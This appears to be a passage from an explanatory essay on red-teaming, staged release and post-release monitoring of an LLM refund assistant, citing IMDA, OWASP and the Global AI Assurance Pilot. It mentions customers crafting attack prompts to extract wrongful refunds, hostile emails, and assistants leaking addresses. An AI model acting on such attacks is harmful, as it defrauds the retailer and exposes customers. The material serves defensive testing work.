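Larger refunds can go to staff for approval. If staff reject nine in ten fraudulent requests, the 15 successes with a $5,000 cap fall to 1.5, and the loss falls to $7,500. This assumes staff stay attentive. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's information and media regulator, warns that a high volume of outputs makes lapses and decision fatigue more likely.

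None of these limits protects customers' addresses, for which the retailer still needs an order tool that returns only the logged-in customer's records.

### Opening the application to a few people first

In a staged release, the retailer first opens the refund assistant to, say, 2% of its customers. They ask ordinary customer questions and use the real system with real orders, so the premise that the tested system is the released one now holds. AI Verify Foundation found this approach common among the 17 applications in its pilot, of which seven were in beta or open only to selected users, nine were fully live, and one was still in testing.

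Suppose 10,000 conversations pass without a detected incident. If monitoring catches every incident, the usual upper bound on the incident rate for these users is about 3 in 10,000 conversations. If monitoring catches only half of incidents, the bound doubles to about 6 in 10,000. With 100,000 conversations a month after full release, there could be up to about 30 incidents a month at the first rate and 60 at the second.

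A stage of this size is good at exposing fairly common faults. If one conversation in 1,000 went wrong and monitoring caught half of these, the chance of detecting no incidents in 10,000 conversations would be below 1%. The stage provides much less evidence about attackers. If 1% of conversations are hostile, the 10,000 include only about 100 attacks. Even if none succeeded, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 3%, ten times the scan's bound. Attackers may also stay away until the assistant is open to everyone. The scan therefore covers attackers and the staged release mostly covers ordinary customers, so neither can replace the other.

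The result also depends on who the first users are. Employees or enthusiastic volunteers may write more clearly and forgive more mistakes than the average customer, so a random 2% of customers is a better first group. If 500 people held 20 conversations each, the 10,000 conversations are not fully independent. For a fault that depends on the customer, such as sharing a surname with somebody else, the sample size is closer to 500, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% of customers affected.

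The first users bear the risk of the experiment. If one conversation in 1,000 has a fault, about ten users would encounter it before the stage ended. This is tolerable if the assistant gets a delivery date wrong, but hardly if it tells someone where their former partner now lives. The retailer can also lower the risk by expanding the assistant's permissions in stages. The assistant might begin by drafting refunds for staff to approve, then issue refunds of up to $20 itself, with the limit rising to $50 only after a month without serious problems.

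### Monitoring and the power to stop

The bound of 6 in 10,000 above assumed that monitoring detects half of all incidents. A team could test this by staging 40 harmless incidents with invented customers, spread over several weeks and types of failure, and counting how many produce an alert. If 20 do, the detection rate is about half. With only 40 trials, though, it could plausibly be as low as a third, which would raise the bound to about 9 in 10,000. The measured rate also applies only to the types of incident the team staged.

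Monitoring after release should not rely only on the language-model judge used in the scan. In a guest article for AI Verify Foundation, Leigh Bates of PwC lists as an advantage that a judge built for testing can also be used after release. Reusing the judge saves money, but it will probably miss the same kinds of harmful reply that it missed in the scan, so the monitoring results would seem to confirm the scan even though both made the same mistake.

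Records outside the conversation are a better check. Each night, the retailer can compare the refunds it has paid with the returns its warehouse has received. This catches wrongful refunds whether an attacker, a confused customer or a software bug caused them, and nobody has to judge the wording of a conversation. Complaints and cases where staff overrule the assistant are also useful. These checks help make harms visible, but only if the application keeps enough detail, and AI Verify Foundation notes that not all applications do. Because stored conversations can leak, the team should keep only what is needed for the checks.

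Detection limits the damage only if somebody acts on it. Suppose again that 15 attacks a month succeed and that monitoring detects each with a probability of one half. On average, the second successful attack is the first it detects. If the team switches off refunds immediately, it will have lost an average of $10,000 with a $5,000 cap or $100 with a $50 cap. With the higher cap, each day of delay adds an average of $2,500, so taking a week to find the person in charge adds $17,500.

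Those averages are calculated as if attacks were spread evenly over time. If somebody publishes a working attack prompt on a Friday evening, hundreds of people may try it before Monday, so the payment software should automatically suspend refunds when they exceed the daily limit.

The retailer also has to decide before release who may withdraw the assistant. Ideally this person doesn't answer to the manager who promised the launch date, since that would recreate the conflict of interest that Feffer and colleagues describe. A separate switch for the refund tool makes the decision easier, because the assistant can keep answering questions about deliveries while the team investigates. The team should try the switch at least once and make sure staff can take over refunds. Withdrawal stops further losses, but it can't recover an address the assistant has already given to a stranger.

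### What current guidance asks for

In official and professional guidance, a scan is one step in a longer process. IMDA asks organisations to identify the relevant risks, set thresholds, test the whole application and its components, and then decide whether the results are good enough. It judges severity partly by which other systems the application connects to and whether the public uses it. By these criteria, the retailer's staff assistant needs much less testing than its refund assistant. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), which introduces a UK government framework, also states that not every project needs every test.

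IMDA wants teams to set thresholds before they test, so that they can't change them to fit the results. For severe or illegal content, the threshold on a benchmark should be zero. IMDA concedes that even then, a pass indicates only that the developer has dealt with the known cases, and the application may still produce such content in rare cases.

For other content, it is normal to tolerate some unsafe responses. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses, so an application could pass the full set with 80 unsafe responses. The reasoning is that most users are benign and no application can resist every creative attack. In high-stakes categories, a single failure still requires investigation.

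IMDA also lets teams relax a threshold after testing if they can justify it, for example by having added a safeguard further along. The $50 cap would be a sound reason to accept a higher attack success rate, but an approaching launch date would not. These two kinds of reason can be hard to tell apart in a meeting, so the team should record the original threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

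IMDA recommends that after release, teams test a smaller set of prompts on a schedule, run new tests when users report something unexpected, and repeat the original tests after a significant change. Repeating those tests would not be enough after a change such as connecting the mailbox, but IMDA also says that teams may need to revisit the risk assessment after making improvements.

IMDA describes its advice as aligned with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the framework's generative AI profile. It refers in particular to the first two parts of the framework's "Measure" function, which cover choosing measurements and evaluating systems.

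OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (20 October 2026) divides red teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. An off-the-shelf scan mostly covers exploitation and produces part of the report. Planning includes defining objectives and assembling people with the right mix of skills, according to the security company NeuralTrust. For the retailer, attack surface mapping should reveal the mailbox, and impact assessment should raise the question of the refund cap. OWASP also asks for reproducible findings and for a link between red teaming and the staff who defend the live system. OWASP's earlier guide already covered how components interact in production, according to Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming*.

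In 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms for the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The rules excluded proofs of concept and required an outside party to test the application itself, not just the model. The organisations were most concerned about accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to the use, and content safety. Testers used four methods, including red teaming, which they applied to seven of the applications.

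Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases because deciding what to test took much of their time. Even if 300 independent cases produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be up to 1%. Participants in 13 of the 17 projects struggled to find or generate suitable test data. Fourteen projects used language models as judges, and 13 used human reviewers, often to check the automated scores.

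One of the pilot's recommendations is to test the steps inside an application as well as its final output. At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up care. The testing firm SoftServe checked the facts the model had extracted against an expert's version, then ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. The retailer could similarly compare each refund the assistant requests with the order record before paying it. A judge that reads only the reply might accept "Your refund is on its way" even if the assistant had requested the wrong amount.

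The pilot does not show that this testing made the applications safer. The organisers chose not to seek access to the test results, so they could learn how firms test but not how many faults the firms found or missed. Customers also cannot yet assume that two firms would reach the same verdict. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants ask for accreditation of testing firms and for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result. Testing firms would benefit from both, but so would a retailer choosing between them.

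### What a scan report must state

Feffer and colleagues ask that a red-teaming report include, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, the repairs that followed and any other evaluations of the system. They also want it to name significant risks that the testers knowingly left out. For a release decision, a scan report needs five entries. A report on the refund assistant might fill them in like this:

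- **Configuration:** The team scanned a staging copy with the live model version, system prompt and filters. The payment service was a test version with the $50 cap. The support mailbox was not connected. The entry also gives the version of the scanner and the probes it ran.
- **Threat model:** The attackers are customers who want money the shop doesn't owe them. They use the chat window and can try as often as they like. An attack succeeds if the payment software receives a refund request that the returns policy forbids.
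- **Independent attempts:** The scanner sent 1,000 prompts, made from 50 seeds in 20 variants each, and recorded no successes. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.3% if all the prompts count as independent and 5.8% if only the seeds do.
- **Judge error:** Staff gave the judge 60 replies that they knew to be violations, and it caught 54. At that catch rate of 90%, the bounds rise to 0.33% and 6.4%.
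- **Untested risks:** The scan did not cover hostile emails, languages other than English, conversations of more than ten replies, wrong answers about the returns policy or repeated refunds on one order. Beside each risk stands the test or limit that will deal with it, or the name of the manager who has accepted it.

From these entries, a manager can estimate that 5,000 attacks a month could cost between about $830 and $16,000, depending on how far variants of the same seed count as separate evidence. If the assistant saves $10,000 a month, the upper figure would exceed the savings. The team could scan again with several hundred new seeds or limit total refunds to $300 a day, which would keep the monthly loss to about $9,000 even if the scan had missed every attack that works.
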